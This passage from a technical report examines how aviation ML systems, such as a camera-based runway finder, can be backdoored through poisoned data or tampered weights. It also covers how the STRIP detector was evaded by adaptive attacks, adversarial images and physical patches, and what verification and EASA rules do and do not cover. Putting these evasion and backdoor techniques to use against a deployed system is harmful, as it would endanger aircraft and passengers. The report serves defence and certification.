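| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 0.5% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to put a backdoor in a detector. Raising the share of poisoned images either failed to help or damaged normal performance. Their stronger attack also lowered the standard detection score on clean images by 1 to 6 points, depending on the detector. A company might notice this drop if it trained its own clean version for comparison, but a buyer of a finished network would have nothing to compare it with. The results suggest that the runway finder's maker needs to protect the training program and the computers that run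 it at least as much as the images.

*CIS-BA* (2025) found data poisoning more effective. It tested an older detector, YOLOv3, and used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. The attack's success rate stopped rising once about 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger, and normal detection remained stable. These results do not contradict those of Dunnett and colleagues, who used a different trigger and detector, but together they mean that an applicant cannot name a safe percentage of bad data.

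A trigger can also be an ordinary object. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a driving system that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. The trigger was a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, and it corrupted the prediction in 92.5% of cases and the planned driving path in 86.2%. A rider in blue triggered the wrong path in only 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Somebody reviewing the training images would have no reason to question a picture of a delivery rider. Airports have many similarly ordinary objects that could serve as triggers, such as a service vehicle of a particular colour parked near the runway threshold.

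### STRIP, and what attackers did to it

STRIP, which EASA suggests applying before a model enters service, relies on the fact that many triggers work whatever else is in the image. It has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the image under test and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run the blended images through the network, which gives each one a probability yᵢ for every possible class i.
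3. Calculate the entropy of each result, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, and average it over the N copies. Entropy is low when the network is confident of a single class and high when it spreads its probability over many.
4. Flag the original image if the average is below a threshold.

Blending an image of an ordinary 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 changes the network's classification, but if the 8 carries the trigger, the network still classifies the blended image as a 7 with high confidence.

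The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. For one network that sorted photographs into ten classes, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Gao and colleagues accepted false alarms on 1% of clean images, which put the threshold at 0.28, and the method caught all 2,000 triggered images. On the digit network with the square trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false-alarm rate.

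A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for use in flight. If the runway finder processed ten images a second during the last minute of an approach, STRIP would raise about six false alarms per landing. With ten blended copies, STRIP also added about 6 milliseconds to a calculation that otherwise took less than 5.

A more basic difficulty is that STRIP inspects images, not networks, so running it before service cannot reveal a trigger that is absent from the test images. The runway finder's maker could instead run it on the training images, since any poisoned ones must contain the trigger. It could not do so if it bought the network already trained and the seller kept the data.

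STRIP would also need changes for a network that outputs a position instead of a class. Engineers could measure how widely the N position estimates scatter, which would reveal a backdoor that always reported the same position. But the attacker in the example above wants to shift the estimate 30 metres from the runway's true position. The output would still depend on the rest of the image, so the estimates would scatter much as they do for a clean image.

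Gao and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in STRIP. They trained a backdoor that worked when the trigger appeared on images of certain classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, but mostly not on ships or trucks. The model's answers were then less consistent when other images were blended in, and they concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

Gao and colleagues also attacked their own method by adding training images that blended the trigger with other pictures and had random labels. The network learned to give uncertain answers to blended images with the trigger, so their entropy looked like that of clean ones. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. However, they pointed out that the attack also raised the entropy of clean images from an average of 1.11 to always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A defender who knew what to expect could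 notice the difference.

Attackers soon found ways around STRIP. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to keep the entropy of both clean and triggered images close to that of the original network. Accuracy fell from 99.12% to 97.36% on clean images and from 99.97% to 95.16% on triggered ones. *HaS-Nets* (2020) treated STRIP as vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP flagged none of 20 images containing an invisible trigger, although the sample was small. STRIP can still catch a careless attacker, but it should carry little weight in a security case that assumes the attacker knows the method published in 2019.

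### Searching the finished network

A company without the training data can examine the network itself. The American intelligence research agency IARPA funded several years of work on this in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when the examiner has similar ones for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the network to find a pattern that would set off a backdoor. It needs far more computing time but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

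Good results in such competitions may not hold against a careful attacker. The experiments in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used the smallest share of poisoned images that still let the attack succeed about 90% of the time. Existing detectors performed worse against these attacks than in their original papers, where the attackers had poisoned far more of the data.

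Detectors can also find triggers that nobody planted. A network may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues found that attackers may be able to exploit these "natural trojans" too. The runway finder's maker may be unable to tell whether a pattern that makes the network fail comes from sabotage or from a gap in the data. The cause matters less for certification, since the network is unsafe either way, than for the company's security staff, who need to know whether to look for an intruder.

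Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that the treated network is clean. Dunnett and colleagues briefly retrained their detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, but in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40% of the marked signs. If the maker finds a backdoor, discarding the network and training a new one from data it trusts would be safer than repairing the old one.

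### Changes after training

An attacker without access to the training data may still be able to access the weights. The weights need a different control at each stage between the training computer and the aircraft, and each control has limits.

| Where the change occurs | Control | What the control cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored training data | A hash of every file, recorded on delivery | Whether the data were already malicious on delivery |
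| Stored weight file | Configuration record with the hash of the approved version | Whether the approved version has a backdoor |
| Conversion for the airborne computer | Comparison of weights, structure and outputs | Whether the trained network had a backdoor |
| Delivery and loading | Digital signature and version check | Whether somebody misused the signing key; later changes in memory |
| Memory in flight | Error-correcting memory and repeated hash checks | Changes between one check and the next |

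Several programs convert a trained network before it can run in an aircraft. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues carried out this conversion for two helicopter functions at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. They exported each network to a common file format, generated C code from it and compiled the code for an embedded processor. They always had to adjust the exported file before the code generators would accept it, and they rebuilt one of the networks by hand because no generator supported all its operations. Someone making such adjustments could change the network's behaviour, by accident or on purpose.

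To check the result, they worked out how far the airborne network could differ from the trained one. Let f(x) be the true answer, f₁(x) the trained network's answer and f₂(x) the airborne network's answer. Then

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

If the designer allows a maximum error of 1.0 and the trained network's largest error is 0.55, conversion must add no more than 0.45. Valot and colleagues derived similar margins for other measures of accuracy and applied the strictest, which was 0.008 for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The version on the embedded processor differed from the original by at most 0.0000007 over 4,288 test inputs. A version with 16-bit floating-point numbers also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but one with 12-bit integers failed, with a difference of 0.02.

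This is strong evidence against rounding problems and careless mistakes but weak evidence against sabotage, because Valot and colleagues compared the two networks only on inputs from the test set. A backdoor added during conversion would produce no difference on those inputs, and an accurate conversion would preserve any backdoor already in the trained network. Valot and colleagues caution that verification limited to the test set may not be enough even for ordinary purposes.

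The maker can compare the weights as well as the outputs. If conversion keeps the same number format, every weight in the airborne version should equal its original exactly. If conversion rounds the weights, a second team can apply the same rounding rule on a separate computer and compare the two files bit by bit. Either check would detect a change to a single weight, even if no test image revealed it.

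The comparison also has to include the network's structure. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a small extra network that runs beside a robot's controller and multiplies both wheel speeds by a factor it calculates. It has no effect in normal use. The controller's own weights never change, so checking only those weights would not reveal the attack. Checking against a list of every operation in the approved network would expose the addition.

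The maker should calculate the hash of the exact file that passed verification, sign it, and keep the signing key away from the people and computers that train networks. Otherwise an intruder on the training computer could alter the network and sign it too. Before accepting a file, the aircraft calculates the hash again and uses the maker's public key to check the signature. It should also check the version, because an old file with a known weakness still has a valid signature. It should run these checks on the copy it will run, so that nobody can substitute another file afterward.

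A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the training data were clean. If the maker unknowingly trains the runway finder on the images with white crosses, it will sign the resulting model and every aircraft will accept it.

The maker also needs a way to replace the signature method. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithm.

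A signature check at loading doesn't protect a network's weights from later changes in the computer's memory. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites an attack called TrojViT that inserts a backdoor into an image-recognition network by flipping bits in memory, without poisoning any training data. It relies on RowHammer, a flaw in some memory chips that lets a program repeatedly access one part of memory to change nearby bits it has no permission to write. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping a single bit, the highest in the exponent, turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A change that large would probably make the network fail visibly, so an attacker who wants a backdoor has to choose bits with subtler effects.

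Avionics engineers already protect against random bit flips, which cosmic radiation can cause. Error-correcting memory typically repairs one wrong bit in a group and detects two, but an attacker may be able to flip more. The computer can also recalculate the hash of the weights at intervals, but if it does so once a minute, an altered network could run undetected for most of a minute, which is long enough to affect a landing. The best protection is to keep untrusted software off the computer that runs the network, because RowHammer normally requires the attacker to run a program there.

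### Who answers for the training computers and the data

Most of the attacks in this section would take place on the ground, possibly years before the maker applies for a certificate. CS 25.1319 and the PISRA cover the aircraft. A separate set of European rules, Part-IS, covers the organisations that design, build, maintain and operate it. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Information Security* (2024) brings together the two regulations behind Part-IS:

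- Delegated Regulation 2022/1645 covers design and production organisations and airport operators, and became applicable on 16 October 2025.
- Implementing Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance and training organisations, air traffic services and the authorities themselves, and became applicable on 22 February 2026.

Each organisation must run an information security management system. It must assess risks that could affect aviation safety, reduce those it cannot accept, and detect, respond to and recover from incidents. EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2023) notes that an incident may affect safety immediately at some organisations and only after a delay at others. Poisoned training data is an extreme example of a delayed effect. EASA later added to this guidance through *ED Decision 2025/014/R* (2025), which applies from the same date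 in February 2026 as the second regulation.

If someone broke into the computers the maker used to train the runway finder, both Part-IS and the certification rules would matter. Under Part-IS, an approved design organisation would have to deal with the intrusion and manage the risk of another. Under the certification rules, the applicant would have to show that the network in the aircraft is still acceptably safe, which requires examining the network itself, however well the security system is run. The boundary between the two sets of rules has evidently caused confusion, because EASA's first answers to common questions about Part-IS included a separate category on its relationship with certified products.

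Industry had asked for more specific guidance. In *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body for American manufacturers, warned that existing guidance gave no protection against data poisoning. It said DO-178C and the security standards could help protect the software on the aircraft but were insufficient for the training data and the environment in which engineers train the model. EASA's Issue 02, published a month later, names poisoning but is not binding. Part-IS has binding requirements, but they are general, and each organisation must work out how to apply them to a training set.

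How the rules apply is least clear when the maker buys its images. A company that sells aerial photographs is unlikely to hold an aviation approval, so Part-IS probably does not apply to it directly. EASA's 2023 guidance proposal asks organisations to identify others that share their security risks and to agree with them on common criteria for assessing those risks. That works between an aircraft manufacturer and an airline, both of which must follow Part-IS, but an image seller with thousands of customers outside aviation has little reason to take part.

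In practice, the applicant must answer to EASA for the data's effect on the aircraft, while the seller is responsible only for what its contract with the maker requires. The maker cannot find out alone where each image came from, who labelled it or who could change it, so the contract should require the seller to disclose this and to report any break-in promptly. If the seller refuses, the maker could buy only the images and label them itself.

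It can also check a random sample of the labels. If 1% of them are wrong, a review of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If only 0.2% are wrong, the same chance requires reviewing about 1,500 labels. The reviewers would still have to notice that a label is 30 metres off. They would find nothing if the attacker had altered only the images and left the labels correct. Dunnett and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on everyday photographs, and it made the model miss about a third of the marked objects.

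A seller may discover a break-in only after the aircraft has entered service. EASA's rules require the holder of a design approval to investigate and report potential unsafe conditions, and the agency can then order a correction through an airworthiness directive. But the holder can only investigate problems it knows about, and the seller may never disclose that someone tampered with the images unless the contract requires it.

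## Adversarial inputs to airborne models

An attacker who cannot reach the training data or the model file can still try to control the finished network's inputs. Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial input needs no preparation during training, because it exploits weaknesses the network already has. The attacker only has to find such a weakness and then place the input in front of the camera or on the link behind it.

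### A small change in the right direction

Engineers describe resistance to such inputs as *local robustness*. A network h_θ is locally robust at an input x if its output stays acceptable for every input x′ within a distance ε of x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ h_θ(x′) is acceptable

For the runway finder, "acceptable" might mean within five metres of the true position. Many researchers define the distance between the original and altered images as the largest change to any single pixel, so with ε = 0.01 an attacker can change every pixel by up to 1% of the range from black to white.

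Suppose a simple detector takes an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a runway if the total is above zero. One image scores +0.2. An attacker can change each pixel by 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

| Change to each pixel | Typical change in score | New score | Decision |
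|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.2 | Runway |
| 0.004 up or down at random | 0.004 either way | About +0.2 | Runway |
| 0.004 down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative | −0.4 | −0.2 | No runway |

Coordinated changes add up across all 10,000 pixels. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 100 here. Random noise would need fifty times its typical effect to flip the decision.

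In a real network, the right direction differs from image to image. The attacker finds it by calculating the gradient, which is the rate at which the score s changes with each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust weights, but the attacker applies it to the image:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This requires the network's parameters, although a copy of the network made through an oracle attack may be close enough. A network could therefore pass a test with a million noisy images and still fail on the first image designed to fool it.

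### Proofs for collision avoidance

The most studied aviation networks take numbers as input rather than images. They were proposed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when and which way to turn. The system's designers used a large lookup table, which the later proposal compressed into neural networks. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes 45 networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories. Each network has only 300 neurons, according to *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023).

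Researchers test their verification tools on ten safety properties of these networks. Each property requires a safe output throughout a defined region of inputs. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Because the networks have only five inputs, such a region can cover a whole class of encounters instead of just the neighbourhood of one example.

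An exact verifier has to account for every way the network can behave. Each neuron either passes its value on or replaces it with zero, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The verifier can rule out most of them in large groups, but it may still run out of time. In the 2023 experiments, exact analysis of one property timed out on three of the networks.

An approximate verifier is faster. It calculates a range that certainly contains every possible output, and if the whole range is safe, it has proved the property. If part of the range is unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those outputs. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and the program calculates x − x, a simple verifier that treats the two x's as independent gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

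Even a complete set of proofs about single advisories does not show that two aircraft will avoid a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most researchers had analysed the networks in isolation (*open-loop* analysis), whereas collision avoidance depends on how the aircraft respond to a series of advisories (*closed-loop* analysis). They found the compressed system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight.

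The proofs also do not protect against false inputs. If an attacker forges radio broadcasts from an aircraft that does not exist, a network that satisfies all ten properties will still advise a turn to avoid it.

### Taxiing by camera

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. The network estimates the distance from the centreline, p, and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline, θ. (This θ is an angle, not the network's parameters.) A conventional controller then sets the steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), which describes a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, gives the rule as

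φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it would steer back by 8.1 degrees. If the network misjudged the distance by one metre in a single image, the steering would change by only 0.74 degrees, and the controller could correct the error using the next image. An attacker therefore has to mislead the network in many consecutive images, preferably in the same direction.

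For this reason, researchers often test the whole loop. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team at Berkeley ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator for 30 seconds from each set of starting conditions. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A requirement in metres is easier to relate to safety than a limit on changes to pixels. Boeing did not at first tell the team which images it had used for training, so the team was in much the same position as a company that buys a finished network.

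Other researchers made the network small enough to verify. The design in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the image to 8 by 16 pixels. It also keeps the average brightness at 0.5, which should reduce the effect of uniform brightness changes. The network has only 32 neurons that can switch between passing a value on and replacing it with zero. The researchers expected the smaller input to make the network harder to fool and quicker to verify. But 128 pixels may be too few for a system that has to locate a distant runway threshold.

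*SAVER* uses random sampling, so the size of the network matters much less. Its researchers added random noise to every pixel and checked whether an aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline came within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres. They wanted to estimate the probability to within 0.1, with at most a 0.001 chance of being wrong. The number of runs this requires is

ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 380.05

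which they rounded up to 381. The test showed that TaxiNet could not meet the 1-metre limit with at least 90% probability. This is useful evidence about a noisy camera, but the noise was random, and an attacker's changes are not.

### Finding the runway

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a small network would still find a runway when the image changed slightly. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken between about 0.6 and 2 kilometres from the runway. The network draws a box around the runway. The box counted as stable only if its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

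The table gives the share of boxes proved stable. Both columns use the same network and the same method for bounding its outputs, and differ only in how the verifier calculates the overlap from those bounds.

| Change to the image | Size | Simple overlap calculation | Exact overlap calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
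| Same brightness change everywhere | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The network did not become more robust between the two columns, so a low figure may only mean that the verifier is imprecise. An assessor should not read 27.8% as evidence that attacks succeed on the other images.

The changes to individual pixels are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step is about 0.0039, so a change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a step, too small for an ordinary digital camera to record. The researchers also considered a second network that would find the runway's corners inside the box. Another team had verified such a network, but could prove all its test cases only for changes of up to 0.00000001. The two stages together could therefore have a full guarantee only for changes of up to about 1/400,000 of a brightness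 step.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a landing aid much more like the runway finder. A modern detector finds the runway's four corners, and a conventional geometric program calculates the aircraft's position from them. Their test images came from the collection described in *LARD 2.0* (2026). They rotated 100 images, as if the aircraft were rolling, and changed the contrast, rather than altering individual pixels. They counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure.

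The study compared three ways of searching for the worst combination of roll and contrast. A gradient attack follows the direction in which the error grows. Random search tries combinations at random. GeoRobust divides the range into rectangles, tests each one, and keeps subdividing those that might contain the worst case. GeoRobust found the most failures. With up to 10 degrees of roll and moderate changes in contrast, it pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image, while the gradient attack levelled off at about 500 metres. With contrast included, the gradient attack did worse than random search.

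The gradient attack fails because the error rises and falls repeatedly as the image rotates, so the search stops at a minor peak. Gradients are very effective when an attacker can change thousands of pixels separately, but much less so with only two settings to adjust. A supplier that ran only a standard gradient attack could have reported good robustness for a system that random guessing would have broken. LM-13 calls for adversarial test cases but doesn't specify the attack, so EASA would have to notice the poor choice itself.

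The landing aid was also more sensitive close to the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, around 15 degrees of roll was enough to make it fail on more than 90% of images, compared with around 30 degrees farther out. Airliners roll this much in heavy turbulence, so the failure is a safety problem even without an attacker.

Some caution is needed with these numbers. Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 metres when the detector missed the runway, so their failure rate combines images that gave no position with images that gave a wrong one. A crew that knows the system has stopped working is in much less danger than one that trusts a false position. Theau and Ducoffe also filled the empty corners of each rotated image with a mirror image of its edges, whereas a real camera would show more ground there. The limit of 1,000 metres is also very generous. The median error on unaltered images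 was about 200 metres, and an attack that shifted the runway's apparent position by 30 metres would not count as a failure.

### What the evidence establishes

*Certified smoothing* offers a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify. Engineers make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, and use the answer that the network gives most often. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, and p is more than one half, then no change smaller than

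R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The guarantee is probabilistic because engineers have to estimate p from a limited number of copies.

Suppose the network gives the same answer for 1,000 copies with σ = 0.25. The engineers can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 0.62. If a change of this size is spread evenly over a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, each value changes by about 0.0014, or a third of a brightness step. If each run takes 5 milliseconds, checking one image takes five seconds, which is too slow during a landing unless many processors share the work. Noise this strong might also hide a distant runway.

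*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies another statistical method, conformal prediction, to runway detectors. This method adds a margin to the detector's bounding box and sets the margin's size using the detector's errors on a separate set of images.

| Evidence | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack testing | The chosen attacks found no failure in the time allowed | Stronger attacks; other images |
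| Formal verification | No failure exists within ε of the images examined | Larger changes; other images; networks too large for the verifier |
| Certified smoothing | With a stated confidence, no change smaller than R alters the most common answer | Larger changes; whether that answer is correct |
| Conformal prediction | The enlarged box contains the runway in a chosen share of similar images | Images that an attacker has selected or altered |

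An attack test can be more informative when the network fails it than when it passes. If the tester finds an image that shifts the network's estimate of the runway's position by 30 metres, anyone can rerun it and confirm the problem, whereas finding nothing may mean that the network is robust or that the attack was weak.

None of this evidence gives a probability of failure per flight hour, which safety assessments limit to about 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition. Calculating that probability would require knowing how often people attack and how often they succeed. Nobody knows how often attacks will occur, and the success rate changes whenever attackers learn something new. An attacker can also reuse an image that works, so one success makes the next more likely.

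Proving the network stable within ε of each test image would also cover almost none of the images that the camera will record in flight, whether there were 40 test images or 40 million. With ε at a tenth of a brightness step, ordinary sensor noise would make the next frame differ from the tested image by more than ε.

To show by sampling, with 99.9% confidence, that a taxiing system fails in fewer than one run in a billion, engineers would need about 6.9 billion simulated runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is about 6,600 years of taxiing. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions they sampled, not to those an attacker would choose.

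### Independent sensors and conventional checks

Designers can also limit the effects of a network's errors. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs with two different networks. Different people developed them in different programming languages, using training images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks name different signs or draw boxes that overlap too little. But to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, the researchers had to accept boxes whose shared area was as little as 32% of their combined area. Two boxes of equal size can meet that limit even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. Both networks also use the same camera, so a misleading sign reaches both.

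A different kind of sensor gives better protection. The runway finder could compare its position with satellite navigation or a radio landing system, and a conventional program could reject a runway that appears to jump sideways between frames or has an impossible width. But Theau and Ducoffe describe camera-based landing as a backup for when those radio signals are weak, jammed or unavailable. If the crew uses the runway finder only at such times, the comparison will be unavailable when they need it. An attacker could also prevent the comparison by jamming the signal first. The designer would then need a source that does not rely on radio, such as inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's movements from its last known position.

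### Patches in the real world

An attacker needs access to the camera link or the computer to change individual pixels, but not to use a printed or painted pattern. The pattern does have to keep working as the light, distance and viewing angle change. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), researchers tested printed patterns designed to hide cars from a detector viewing them from above, placing the patterns on and around the cars. The effect varied with the light, weather, season and distance, but they concluded that such attacks are a realistic threat. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that printed patterns of this kind lowered the detector's score for the presence of a car by 25% to 85%.

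According to the survey, patterns placed around a car suit stationary scenes such as car parks. A runway is also stationary, and every aircraft that lands on it follows nearly the same path, so an attacker could design a pattern for that view. Size is a greater obstacle for the attacker. In the images that Cohen and colleagues used, the box around the whole runway covered only 70 to 706 of 65,536 pixels, and a mark a few metres wide might fill less than one pixel at that distance. A higher-resolution camera would help the pilot, but it would also help the attacker by making the mark detectable earlier in the approach.

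These results came from a car detector, so the percentages cannot be applied to a runway detector. They do justify a test in which the manufacturer would optimise patterns against its own network, print the most effective ones at full size and fly approaches over them in different light.

### Paint, light and false signals

The applicable requirements depend on whether the maker carries out such a test for safety, for security or for both. Whether the security requirements apply depends on the definition of IUEI. RTCA's summary of DO-356A includes "forged data" but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance. GlobalSpec's entry for the earlier ED-202 also excludes physical attacks, but it refers to "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces" and to electromagnetic *jamming* instead of disturbance. DO-356A no longer limits the information and interfaces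 to electronic ones, which makes it easier to argue that a camera's view of the ground is included.

Somebody who paints a marking to create a false runway position is arguably feeding forged data to the aircraft through its camera. The reason for excluding physical attacks also seems not to apply. RTCA leaves those attacks to aviation security, under a separate international standard, and the FAA leaves acts such as contaminating fuel and cutting wires to other agencies. Those acts damage the aircraft, whereas the painted marking changes only its software's output. A security assessment also grades attacks by difficulty, which suits a deliberate act.

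The main objection to counting painting as intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) is that painting isn't electronic. EASA's glossary for its organisational security rules defines IUEI as deliberate "electronic activities or communications" without proper authorisation. EASA's 2020 decision on aircraft security likewise referred to interaction with the aircraft's on-board electronic networks and systems. The United States has proposed a similar limit for drones, under which IUEI would include attacks through the software supply chain but not physical attacks or jamming, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*.

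The case for treating the marking as a matter of robustness is simpler. A network should not misplace a runway because of an unusual mark, whether an attacker painted it, a building crew left temporary lines or tyres left rubber. Delseny and colleagues list robustness among the main challenges in certifying machine learning, although they leave cybersecurity out of their scope. The weakness of this approach is that the manufacturer writes the ODD, so it could limit the ODD to runways with standard markings and then argue that the painted pattern lies outside it. It could also argue that such patterns are too rare to matter, which may be true of accidental ones but is irrelevant if somebody paints one on purpose.

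A strict reader could conclude that neither process applies, because the FAA's safety guidance excludes sabotage and the security standards exclude physical attacks. Airport security may not help either if the pattern is on a roof or in a field beyond the fence. This reading follows the wording closely, but it would leave no one responsible for examining a foreseeable way to mislead an aircraft.

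EASA's concept paper most supports treating a painted marking as a robustness problem, since LM-13 calls for adversarial test cases however the input reaches the camera. Treating it as a security problem is also reasonable under IS-01, which covers threats that machine learning introduces and does not require an evasion attack to pass through a network. However, EASA bases its information security objectives on the existing security risk assessment. AMC 20-42 limits that assessment to intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) and refers readers to a EUROCAE glossary for its terms. An applicant could therefore test painted markings and still deny that they belong in its security assessment.

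The choice matters because a monitor or backup system can make up for a partly unmet robustness objective but not for a security one. If the maker treats the marking only as a robustness problem, it may never have to show that its monitor works against someone trying to defeat it. The maker should include the marking in both assessments, and EASA should state this in the text.

An attacker might instead use a projector to draw false lines beside the runway at night. A projector is an electronic device, so this fits EASA's glossary better than paint does, even though the camera records the same pattern. RTCA's exclusion for electromagnetic disturbance does not seem to apply, although an applicant might claim that it does because light is electromagnetic. Engineers normally use the term for interference with circuits and radio receivers, and here the camera works perfectly. The exclusion would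 be easier to defend for a laser that blinds the camera. The robustness argument is fairly strong, since a sensible ODD would include wet runways, whose reflections can look like extra lights, but those reflections do not cover a pattern optimised against the network. If the applicant relied on both exclusions, projection would be even harder to deal with than paint, because it would leave nothing for an airport inspector to find in the morning. The maker should treat projection and paint alike.

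A spoofed radio signal is the clearest case for security, because the attacker sends forged data to an aircraft receiver. Aviation Week's *EASA partners with IATA to counter GNSS spoofing & jamming threat* explains that jamming blocks a satellite navigation signal while spoofing sends false information, and places both in "the domain of Cybersecurity". The definition of IUEI is narrower and excludes jamming. The ordinary safety assessment already has to consider the loss of a receiver's signal, which makes this difference less serious. Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming because the false position may look entirely normal.

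Robustness testing does little against spoofing for the same reason. If the false position is one that the aircraft could really have, the network's input is not unusual, and the defence has to be authenticating the signal or comparing it with another source. DO-326A's exclusion of GPS makes sense for the satellites and ground stations, which the applicant cannot protect, but it is a poor reason to ignore what the aircraft does with a false signal. An applicant might still cite the exclusion to argue that spoofing, too, falls outside the security process.

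Under AMC 20-42, after an aircraft enters service, the applicant should consider whether a reported occurrence could have come from IUEI. If a crew reports that the runway finder put the runway in the wrong place, investigators can check the model file and the loading records for tampering. Paint and projected light would leave no trace in either, so they would also need the camera images, which the aircraft will have only if the maker decided beforehand to record them.

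## How the objectives are being turned into European rules

Under EASA's definitions, whether painting a false runway marking counts as a security threat depends largely on the word "electronic". The EU's AI Act has no such limit. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, which covers a pattern on the ground as well as altered pixels. But the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft. They must first be brought into aviation law, and EASA is still writing the rules to do this.

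### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must also, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. The table compares the attacks in Article 15 with those that EASA suggests considering under IS-01, the Issue 02 objective on identifying security risks.

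| Attack | Article 15 | EASA's list under IS-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the training data | Data poisoning | Poisoning |
| Altering a pre-trained network that the developer starts from | Model poisoning | Not named separately |
| Supplying misleading inputs | Adversarial examples or model evasion | Evasion |
| Extracting information about the model or its data | Confidentiality attacks | Oracle attacks |
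| Exploiting weaknesses in the model | Model flaws | Not named separately |
| Altering the finished model | Covered only by the general duty to resist attacks | Not named |

The row on pre-trained networks matters if the maker of the runway finder starts from a network that someone else trained for general image recognition. Article 15 expressly names that starting network as a target of attack, but a maker who followed EASA's short list might examine only its own runway images.

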